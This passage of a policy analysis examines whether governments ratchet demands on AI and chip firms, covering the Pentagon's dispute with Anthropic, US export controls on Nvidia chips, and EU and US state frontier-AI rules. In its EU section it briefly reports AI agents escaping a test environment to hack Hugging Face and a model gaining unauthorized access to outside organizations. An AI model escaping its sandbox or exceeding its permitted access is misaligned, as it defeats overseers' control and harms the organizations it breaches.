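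Anthropic's earlier cooperation may still have contributed indirectly to the demand. The company adapted Claude for national security work and got it into classified systems. The military came to rely on Claude, so the remaining limits affected far more of what it did. A developer that had stayed out of defense work would never have received the demand. But no document in Lin's order shows that the Pentagon asked for more because it had learned that Anthropic conceded easily.

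The penalty for refusing grew from nothing on record in the fall to a government-wide ban by the end of February. It rose because Anthropic refused, so it isn't an example of demands ratcheting after partial compliance, though a company facing such a penalty might also call it ratcheting.

### The Pentagon's case for a standard term

Officials have said they held to one principle throughout. Thubron's *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label* quotes a Pentagon official's statement that "from the very beginning" the dispute was about using technology for all lawful purposes. The fall demand, the January memo and the February ultimatum are consistent with that account, but the July agreement isn't, because the Pentagon signed it with the limits in place.

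A large buyer has good reason to want the same terms from every supplier. If each of five suppliers bans different uses, officers have to remember which model they may use for which job, and a plan that one supplier's terms allow may violate another's. Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, so the Pentagon could reasonably object to a private company adding its own limits, even wise ones.

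Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether its product will be available when the military needs it. The think tank later opposed a rehearing.

Some evidence suggests that Claude had failed government users. The D.C. Circuit says Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing requested tasks. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the refused requests involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model when it had a problem in 2025, and Lin notes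 that Anthropic worked promptly to fix it. Government customers otherwise gave Claude good reviews, according to evidence that Lin treated as undisputed.

However, these incidents came from the model's training, while the Pentagon's demand concerned the contract. A clause permitting all lawful uses lets the military ask Claude for help with an autonomous weapon, but it doesn't make Claude good at the task or stop it from refusing. If Anthropic had signed and Claude had then refused a lawful order, the Pentagon would have had a strong reason to return and ask for a retrained model.

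Michael's public comments suggest that such a request was likely. In an interview reported in The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*, Michael said the designation arose from policy preferences built into Claude through its "constitution," the document of principles that Anthropic uses in training. Anthropic could have met the written demand in full without addressing that complaint.

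### Whether accepting would have ended the matter

Hegseth's ultimatum implied that Anthropic would escape designation if it accepted the clause. But in a court filing, the government said it worried that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance "regardless of" the Pentagon's contractual rights. Lin treated this as an admission that the company couldn't have avoided the penalties just by accepting the terms on February 27. If Lin was right, the threat had the defect Schelling described, and Anthropic had no reason to obey.

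This probably reads too much into the filing. Government lawyers wrote it months later to defend a designation already made, and by then they needed to show a danger that the contract couldn't fix. In February Hegseth tied the penalty directly to refusal. Michael was still trying to close a deal the day after the formal determination, which would have been odd if no agreement could have satisfied the Pentagon. Lin thought officials might well have made a quiet deal once they had punished the company in public. If Anthropic had accepted the terms before the deadline, it would probably have avoided the ban, at least for a while.

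It might not have lasted long. Lin's account of the February meeting doesn't mention any promise about what the Pentagon would ask for next. Anthropic would have been relying on the goodwill of officials who had just threatened it with two incompatible penalties.

There is no record that Anthropic gained anything from partial compliance. The same threat applied to both of its remaining limits, a case of the bundling that Pauly warns about, so Anthropic had no reason to give up one and keep the other.

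### The suppliers that accepted

The best test of ratcheting would compare Anthropic with suppliers that accepted the clause, and OpenAI is the obvious candidate. It announced an agreement with the Pentagon around the time of the ban on Anthropic. Gamereactor's *Pentagon officially labels Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that the agreement covers classified military environments. The Hans India reports that the Pentagon planned to move toward OpenAI's systems during the six-month transition.

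OpenAI's availability helps explain why the Pentagon pressed Anthropic so hard. The Pentagon depended on Claude, which gave it a reason to ask for little, as in the bargaining models. But it expected to be able to replace Claude, much like the firms in the rent experiment that could turn to a second worker.

The terms of OpenAI's agreement bear on whether "all lawful uses" meant the same thing for every supplier. In a February 27 memo that later leaked, Amodei reportedly told Anthropic's staff that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on a "safety layer," which he dismissed as "safety theater." Amodei runs a competitor that had just lost the Pentagon's business, so his memo is poor evidence of how well the layer works. But if OpenAI kept safeguards that can block a lawful request, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI something close to what it had called an intolerable risk from Anthropic. If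 the safeguards can't block anything, the Pentagon has a stronger claim to have treated suppliers alike.

Lin's order mentions OpenAI's agreement only briefly, without giving its terms or any later amendments, so the court record can't show whether acceptance protected OpenAI from further demands. If the Pentagon reopened the agreement to remove a safeguard it had accepted, without a failure or new danger prompting the change, that would be much better evidence of ratcheting than anything in Anthropic's case. If OpenAI won new limits, that would suggest that a supplier can keep some bargaining power after signing.

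There is even less evidence about Google and the other suppliers. Hegseth said that many vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, but he said it during a negotiation, to someone he was trying to pressure. The claim may be true of the companies' managers, but some of their staff did share the concerns, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities.

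### What it costs to say no

Anthropic told the district court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. The estimate is Anthropic's own, but the government didn't rebut it. The July agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, so the threatened penalty was at least ten times the value of the contract. A penalty that large could make a company accept a term it would turn down if it stood to lose only the contract, just as a penalty for refusing raised the regulator's best demand in the bargaining example.

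The two rulings have left a smaller penalty in place. The Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Under Lin's ruling, it can't stop those contractors from using Claude for unrelated business, and the president's order can't keep Claude out of other agencies. But the National Law Review points out that a defense contractor might run its payroll or hiring on software that contains Claude, and that it's unclear whether this counts as using Claude to perform a defense contract. Some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe.

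Refusing also brought Anthropic some benefits. In an April order quoted by Reason (2026), the D.C. Circuit cited a message in which Amodei told employees that the public saw the company as heroes and that its app had reached number two in the App Store. The court later noted reports that Anthropic's valuation had passed $900 billion. A smaller developer that sold mostly to the military might have signed, because it wouldn't have had millions of sympathetic consumers to fall back on.

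Anthropic's usage limits were already in force when the Pentagon signed the July agreement, but that gave the company little protection. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic as a supplier, so it didn't need to change the company's terms or pay for breaking them. Unless the full D.C. Circuit overturns the September ruling, a developer that wants to limit military use will need more than a usage policy. It will also need a contract term that bars later changes and a promise that the government won't treat the limits as a security risk.

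## US export controls on AI chips

The US government changed its limits on AI chip exports more than once after Nvidia had designed products to meet the earlier limits. Nvidia is the leading supplier of chips for training and running AI models, and China once accounted for as much as a quarter of its data center revenue. The government also loosened the limits several times, and in 2025 it started asking for a share of the sales revenue. The Pentagon, by contrast, kept asking Anthropic for the same thing while the penalty for refusing rose.

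### Chips designed around the first limits

The first limits appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. From October 2022, companies needed a license to send China any chip that reached both of these limits:

- **Processing performance of 4,800.** This is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores exactly 4,800.
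- **A link speed of 600 gigabytes per second.** This is how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once.

The bureau said it would refuse most license applications. It said its purpose was to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips and develop AI for military modernization, weapons design and surveillance.

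Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, the A100, scored 4,992 and had a link speed of exactly 600, so it needed a license. Nvidia kept the processor, cut the link speed to 400, and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with the newer H100, which scored 15,832. The version for China, the H800, scored more than three times the rule's processing threshold, but it didn't need a license because its link speed was also 400.

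This was partial compliance, since the chips met the letter of the rule but not its purpose.

### The October 2023 revision

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link speed limit that Nvidia had designed around. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a license for any data center chip that scored 4,800 or more, however slow its links. The bureau said it had learned that some chips the old limits didn't restrict could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

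It also added a limit on performance density, which is a chip's score divided by its area in square millimeters. If a company divided an H100 into four smaller chips, each would score 3,958, under 4,800, and a customer could buy four times as many. But each piece would still have a density of about 19, and the new rule covered any data center chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Weaker chips fell into a second tier, for which exporters could notify the bureau and wait up to 25 days for an objection instead of applying for a license.

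Nvidia (2023) told investors that the new limits covered the A800 and H800. They also covered the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that was not designed to get around export controls. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted that the new limits covered many chips beyond those needed to train the most advanced models.

#### Repair or ratcheting?

Whether the demand grew depends on whether the original demand was the rule's numerical limits or its purpose. The limits became stricter, but the purpose stayed the same, and the A800 had done little to serve it. If the purpose was the demand, the bureau was asking for the part that had not yet been met, and the revision fixed a badly drafted rule.

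That argument has a weakness, because almost any later restriction would also serve the purpose of limiting China's AI. A company can't design a product to satisfy a purpose that broad, which is why regulators publish numerical limits. Nvidia could fairly say that it had asked what it was allowed to sell, received an answer and followed it. The purpose still helps show that restricting the A800 and H800 repaired the original rule, since their processors were as powerful as those the government had just restricted. It doesn't help much with the gaming card, so that part of the revision did more than repair the rule.

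The expansion of the controls was partly foreseeable. The 2022 rule was an interim one, and the bureau asked the public whether "a broader or different scope of control" was warranted. But it didn't say how much the controls might expand or when, so this warning falls short of scheduled tightening.

The third question is whether the limits would have grown without the compliance. If Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China in 2022, the bureau would have had much less reason to remove the link speed limit a year later, so in that sense Nvidia's compliance caused the change. But the bureau tightened the rule because it had learned that slower links didn't prevent a chip from training AI, not because Nvidia had proved easy to pressure or able to bear more. Most of the 2023 revision was therefore a repair prompted by evidence, and the bureau would presumably have made the same repair if a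 university laboratory had pointed out the gap.

### The H20

Fortune (2023) reported in November that Nvidia was already working on another set of chips that wouldn't trigger the new restrictions. The main one, the H20, was a full-sized chip with most of its processing performance removed. To avoid even the notification tier, a chip of this kind needed a processing performance score below 2,400 and a performance density below 3.2.

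| Chip for China | Processing performance | Limit at the time | Other measure | Limit at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 4,800 | Link speed of 400 | 600 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Link speed of 400 | 600 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2,400 | Density of about 2.9 | 3.2 |

The first two chips had to stay under only one of their limits, while the H20 had to stay under both of its limits. Its performance was just over 1 percent below the limit.

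Officials had warned that more restrictions might follow. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) described a "gray zone" of chips that stayed under the new limits but went against the rule's intention, and which the bureau might restrict later. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a defense forum that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular limit and it still let China do AI, she would put it under export controls the next day.

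The official did not immediately act on her warning. Nvidia sold the H20 in China for more than a year, and the warning became less credible as sales continued. On April 9, 2025, the government told the company that it needed a license for the H20, according to Nvidia (2025). The new administration imposed the requirement on Nvidia directly, rather than first publishing new limits for all companies. Nvidia said at the time that the requirement also covered chips with similar memory or link speeds, and that officials were worried the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

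This is a stronger candidate for ratcheting than the 2023 revision. The bureau had chosen the 2023 limits after watching Nvidia design around the first set, so it had good reason to expect that Nvidia would design around the second, as it did. The new demand went beyond the 2023 limits and shifted from processing performance to memory speed, which matters especially for running a finished model.

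There are also reasons to call the H20 restriction evidence-driven. By early 2025 developers were getting better answers from models by running them longer on each question, which raised the value of chips that run models. Fortune (2025) reported in February that Chinese technology companies were increasingly seeking out H20s. If officials concluded from this that the H20 was more dangerous than they had thought, they were responding to new evidence of risk. But they published no analysis comparable to the one in the 2023 rule, so outsiders can't check whether they did. The government also agreed to license the same chip four months later in return for money, which makes it harder to believe that security was the only consideration.

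Nothing on the public record shows that the government restricted the H20 because Nvidia had shown it could bear the loss. But the result for Nvidia was much the same as ratcheting, because it had twice spent money on products that met the published limits and then lost the right to sell them freely.

### Paying for licenses

In July 2025 Nvidia said it would resume H20 sales after getting approval from the White House. A few weeks later, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their chip sales to China in exchange for export licenses, after President Trump met with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to KRDO. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent and that Huang had talked him down.

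Fortune (2025) reported in late August that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent under the agreement but hadn't published a regulation requiring it. Nvidia warned investors that such a request could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that didn't have to pay. Meanwhile, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies.

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced a second deal that would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip than the H20, and give the government 25 percent. Under the rule that followed in January, the bureau would review each license application instead of presuming it would refuse (JD Supra, 2026). A chip qualified if it scored less than 21,000 and its memory could move less than 6,500 gigabytes per second.

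This time the government set the limits to fit existing chips. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the H200 a performance score of 15,832 and a memory speed of 4,800, and AMD's MI325X a score of 20,800 and a memory speed of 6,000. The MI325X is about 1 percent under the performance limit, as the H20 had been.

The government collected its 25 percent as an import tariff. According to Nvidia's August 2026 quarterly report, each H200 had to pass through the United States for inspection before going to China, so the tariff applied on arrival. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why officials preferred a tariff to another informal share of revenue.

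#### From 15 percent to 25

Nvidia agreed to pay 15 percent, and within four months the price was 25 percent. That looks like ratcheting, and Nvidia's agreement to the first deal surely showed the president that it would pay for access to China. When Huang countered 20 percent with 15, he also revealed more about what Nvidia thought the licenses were worth than he would have by simply accepting.

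But the second payment was for a different chip, the H200, which has almost seven times the processing performance of the H20. Before December, the bureau would normally have refused to license it. Nvidia could have made more money on the H200 even at the higher rate. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than $54 billion worth of H200s for 2026. If the tariff applied to the full price, Nvidia would have kept about $40 billion. It had hoped to ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in one quarter of 2025. At $5 billion every quarter, it would have kept $17 billion for the year after paying 15 percent.

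The 25 percent demand came after little more than a promise to pay, so the first payment may also have been too small for anyone to learn much from it. Capital Brief (2025) quotes Nvidia as saying in August 2025 that it had not yet shipped any H20s under the new licenses. KRDO attributes the delay to the government's failure to publish rules for the payment.

The evidence of ratcheting would be much clearer if the government had accepted 15 percent on the H20 and then raised the rate on the same chip. Instead, it charged more for a license to sell a better chip. The precedent could still matter. The next company to ask for an exception should expect to pay for it, and officials who have twice sold exceptions to a security rule have a reason to keep the rule strict enough that companies will want them.

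Nvidia got little in return for what it paid. The US government licensed only small numbers of H200s at first, and China restricted the imports. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, shipments to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue. The company couldn't pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

### When the limits loosened

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
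| October 2022 | License for chips that reach both limits | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Link speed limit dropped, density limit added | Tighter |
| April 2025 | License for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Bureau declines to enforce a worldwide licensing rule | Looser |
| August 2025 | H20 licenses, with an expected 15% payment | Looser, at a price |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200, with a 25% tariff | Looser, at a price |
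| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies | Tighter |

In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The Biden administration had issued the rule in its last week, and companies would have had to comply from May 15. The rule would have required licenses for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world and capped how many some countries could receive. The existing limits on China stayed in place.

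A fixed limit falls further behind the best chips every year, so some loosening may be needed just to keep it equally strict. In 2022 the limit of 4,800 was just below the performance of Nvidia's main product, but by January 2026 the H200 was about 18 months behind the company's best. In the announcement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology." That can justify raising a limit, but it doesn't explain the 25 percent. Democrats in Congress called the H200 decision a huge mistake that would help China's military, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).

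These reversals show that demands on Nvidia sometimes fell as well as rose. They also made planning harder, because a company could lose money either by preparing for a strict rule or by relying on a lenient one.

### Renting instead of buying

While Nvidia redesigned its chips, Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could apparently also stay within the letter of the rules by renting time on them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centers there served customers in China.

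On November 16, 2026, the bureau released a rule against this. Exporters now need a license to supply a data center anywhere in the world if they know that it gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of processing performance, roughly 750 H100s or H200s. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), linked data centers count together, so an operator can't get under the limit by dividing its chips among several buildings. The bureau's 2023 density limit addressed a similar workaround. The new rule also requires licenses for many shipments to five more countries and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

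The bureau maintains that renting these chips to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023, when it banned exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China. If that is right, the demand stayed the same. But the 2023 rule didn't expressly mention renting, and an industry had developed openly on the assumption that it was legal. Such a reinterpretation would count as a new requirement under the backfit rule for American nuclear plants, and by that standard the demand on exporters and data centers grew.

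The data center operators had been warned, however. In 2023 the bureau asked cloud companies for comments on possible further rules, and in May 2025 it said that training AI models for Chinese companies in foreign data centers could be a warning sign of prohibited military uses. The new rule was again a response to a gap in the existing rules, not to a finding that the data centers could meet stricter demands. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

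### Planning for the next change

Announcing tighter export controls in advance gives buyers time to stockpile. When commenters asked for more time to prepare, the bureau replied in 2023 that a six-month delay before the first rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. Officials therefore have an unusual reason not to tighten controls on a preannounced schedule, even though such schedules avoid the ratchet effect in other settings.

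Buyers who expect a restriction can stockpile even when no date has been set. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, while the US government was openly considering tighter limits. Some of that was probably stockpiling, although demand for AI was also growing quickly. H200 orders for 2026 came to about two million chips, nearly three times the 700,000 that Nvidia had in stock.

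Nvidia bore much of the cost of the changes. When the US imposed the H20 requirement, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell and materials it had agreed to buy. It later recovered a little by selling about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China. In 2026, after the US government had loosened its rules, Nvidia took another charge of $0.4 billion on the H200 because demand in China had weakened.

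In January 2026 China's government told some companies to buy H200s only in special circumstances, such as university research, and it was encouraging them to use Chinese chips. Chinese chipmakers had reportedly planned to triple the country's output that year. The repeated changes in American policy gave China reason to expect to lose access to American chips, and therefore to make its own. But China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and analysts also suggested security concerns and bargaining tactics as motives for the limits on H200 purchases. The American controls probably sped up a policy that China would have followed anyway.

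Sales recovered briefly, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. On November 17, the day after the bureau released the rule on renting, interim chief executive Colette Kress said the company had stopped shipping them but didn't say why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Huang, the strongest advocate of selling to China, had just left the company, and members of Congress from both parties were pressing it over China's access to its chips. China was also still refusing large deliveries. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

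## Laws and codes for frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers have usually had more warning of new requirements than Nvidia had of new chip limits, because legislatures in Europe and the American states publish laws months or years before they take effect. The developers' obligations have grown since 2023, mostly on dates announced in advance or after serious incidents. On the public record, governments have seldom demanded more of a developer because it had accepted a smaller demand, though a few episodes in Europe come close.

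### The European code and its signers

The EU agreed its AI Act in 2024. Since August 2, 2025, the Act has required every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model among these risks. EUbusiness reports that providers whose models were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

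These duties are broad, so independent experts wrote a code of practice that explains how to meet them. It came out on July 10, 2025, and signing it is voluntary. It has one chapter on transparency, one on copyright, and one on safety and security that applies only to the most advanced models.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained in its *General FAQ* what companies would gain by signing the code. A signer could use the code to show that it was obeying the Act, and officials would focus their enforcement on whether it followed the code. They would assume good faith if it needed time to put every measure in place. A company that did not sign would have to explain how its own measures met the law, for instance by listing the gaps between them and the code. It might also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because officials would know less about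 what it was doing.

This modest assurance meant that signers could expect fewer questions than other companies, but the Commission set no limit on how many it would ask.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* gave a slightly higher count in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the code, though the EU's AI Act still binds it. According to Newswav, Meta argued that the code would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI.

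Some companies signed in full, one signed in part and one refused, which offers a rare chance to compare companies that complied against one that didn't. If officials later asked more of Anthropic than of Meta, and neither had given them new cause for concern, that would suggest ratcheting.

### Treatment since enforcement began

For the first year the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could not impose fines. It held informal talks with providers about how they were complying. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the Office's approach then as very cooperative. Mätzler's firm represents providers, so this is the view from the companies' side.

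The AI Office's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, on schedule. It can now demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or have a model withdrawn. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* had told providers that the talks would continue and "if anything, intensify," and that officials might use the formal powers where talks weren't enough.

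In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two kinds. The first went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in the informal talks. This is close to the opposite of ratcheting, because the AI Office pressed the companies that had cooperated least. The second covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models, and went to companies including some of the most advanced developers.

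The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. In October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen disclosed that requests had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office wrote to them after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

Two companies signed the code and volunteered documents, and the regulator asked for more. But its requests also concerned two serious incidents from the summer. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A recent Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Officials would very likely have questioned any developer after events like these. The Act had also given them the power to request information,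 starting on a date known in advance. If a company's first answer was incomplete, asking for the rest repeated the original demand rather than raising it.

These letters may not have been new, since the subjects Virkkunen listed match those of the August requests almost exactly. But Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office acted on the advice of a scientific panel that met on October 9.

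According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen also told the panel about incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta. If Meta received no request after its incident, signing the code would start to look like a mistake. If Meta received more requests than OpenAI did, the Commission kept its promise. Outsiders can't check because officials haven't published which companies received requests or how many each received.

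The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the AI Office has about 125 staff. The office has sent letters to more than 30 companies outside the talks, which is some evidence that it isn't concentrating on companies that already answer its questions, as an office that small might.

### Demands that grow through interpretation

A regulator can ask for more without changing the text of the rules. On July 17, 2026, the AI Office met a taskforce of signers to go through parts of the code. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that officials wanted risk assessments to consider how people use a model after release, as well as tests beforehand. They also said a company may rely on a marginal-risk clause only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof. Such a clause lets a developer argue that its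 model adds little to the danger other models already pose.

The demand on signers probably grew by the standard of the American backfit rule, which also covers new staff interpretations of old rules, and they faced it because they had signed. This is the closest case to ratcheting in the European record, but it is not very close, because the measures were in the code from the start and nothing suggests that officials read them strictly because signers had found the first year easy. A stricter reading also affects Meta indirectly, since the Commission expects companies outside the code to compare their own practices with the code.

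The same problem arises in a dispute over whether the Act covers models still in testing. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market, which would exclude the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say the current rules don't cover research, testing and development. If they are right, the Commission is extending the Act beyond its scope, but it is doing so because of a break-in, so this is at most evidence-driven tightening.

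### The digital omnibus

As enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models approached, the EU postponed other parts of the Act. An amending package known as the digital omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. It also added a ban, effective December 2, 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

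The relief came very late. The European Commission's *Article 91* page shows the amended Act as it stood on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money they could have put off spending for 16 months, which left them worse off than companies that had gambled on a delay. Like the late relief that American car makers won from fuel economy standards in the 1980s, the omnibus may lead companies to prepare more slowly for the next deadline.

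| Date | What providers of general-purpose models faced in the EU | Change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary; risk reduction for the most advanced models; optional code | Starting point |
| July 2026 | AI Office's stricter reading of some measures in the code | Rose somewhat, mainly for signers |
| August 2026 | The same duties, now backed by fines and formal requests | Duties stayed; the penalty rose on schedule |
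| October 2026 | Commission's view that the Act reaches models that escape from testing | Disputed |

### From voluntary promises to state laws

In the United States, the sequence began in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test models before release, share information about risks and protect their model weights. These promises were not enforceable. Three months later, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government.

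That was a bigger demand soon after a smaller one, but the White House had said in July that it was preparing an executive order. It hadn't said what the order would require, so it had given a warning but not a schedule of new requirements. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which lowered the demand again.

California's legislature tried to go much further in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and report incidents within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill set strict standards by model size without adequately considering whether companies deployed the systems in high-risk settings.

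Senator Scott Wiener then returned with a less demanding bill, SB 53, which he turned into a transparency measure in July 2025 on the advice of experts convened by Newsom (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) reports that legislators then weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Late amendments narrowed the group of employees it protects as whistleblowers, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). The final law requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, but it doesn't require audits or a way to shut a model down.

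Voluntary compliance may have contributed to a legal duty to publish safety frameworks. Before SB 53, several of the largest developers were already publishing them, which showed legislators that a company could afford to write one. Economists would expect companies that foresaw this result to stop volunteering.

But SB 53 required little of those developers that they weren't already doing voluntarily. The main change for them was that they could no longer stop, and their rivals now had to do the same work. A company that had volunteered might well have welcomed that.

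#### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amended version became law on March 27, 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that the amendment adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. The maximum fines also fell to a tenth of what legislators had first approved, and are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

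The final law is still stricter than California's in places. From January 1, 2027, developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also register with a new state office. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says current guidance has these larger companies send the state a quarterly summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Illinois adds compulsory audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, which compares the three laws.

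State laws offer limited evidence of a ratchet in which each legislature watches developers comply with the last state's law and then asks for a little more. New York doesn't fit this pattern, because it wrote its bill before anyone had complied with California's SB 53 and then cut it back. Illinois fits better, because its law came after developers had spent months under SB 53. But the vetoed SB 1047 had already included yearly audits in 2024, so legislators didn't need to see anyone comply to think of them.

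#### The return of the off switch

In September 2026, both governors began discussing stricter rules. On September 9, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. The laws set standards for who may audit AI systems but don't require developers to have an audit, though a developer that has one may face less legal liability. Nine days later, he signed an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that the order also raises the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies and advancing a government-verified "kill switch." Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required a way to shut models down.

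On September 21, Hochul said New York could also require a kill switch, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) describes this as one of several extensions of the RAISE Act that her government is studying.

Developers who supported the state laws as a settlement have some reason to feel cheated. But New York can't have been reacting to compliance with the RAISE Act, because the act hadn't taken effect. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer are a far more likely cause of the new demands in both states. Neither governor has yet imposed a kill switch, and the earlier deadlines in Newsom's order mostly concern state officials and auditors.

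Analysts who support these laws don't present them as final either. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A developer reading this can expect more requirements but can't tell how many there will be or when they will come.

| Date | What developers faced in the United States | Compared with the step before |
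|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Voluntary testing, information sharing and security | Starting point |
| October 2023 | Federal duty to report safety tests | Rose; revoked in January 2025 |
| September 2024 | SB 1047: shutdown capability, yearly audits, 72-hour reports | Stayed, because Newsom vetoed it |
| January 2026 | SB 53: published framework, 15-day reports, whistleblower protection | Rose, but to well below SB 1047 |
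| March 2026 | RAISE Act amended before taking effect | Fell from the legislature's version |
| September 2026 | California's laws on auditors; kill switches under study | Stayed, with warnings of more |
| January 2027 | RAISE Act: registration, 72-hour reports, quarterly risk summaries | Rises on schedule |
| 2028 | Compulsory yearly audits in Illinois | Rises on schedule |

### Federal attempts to override the states

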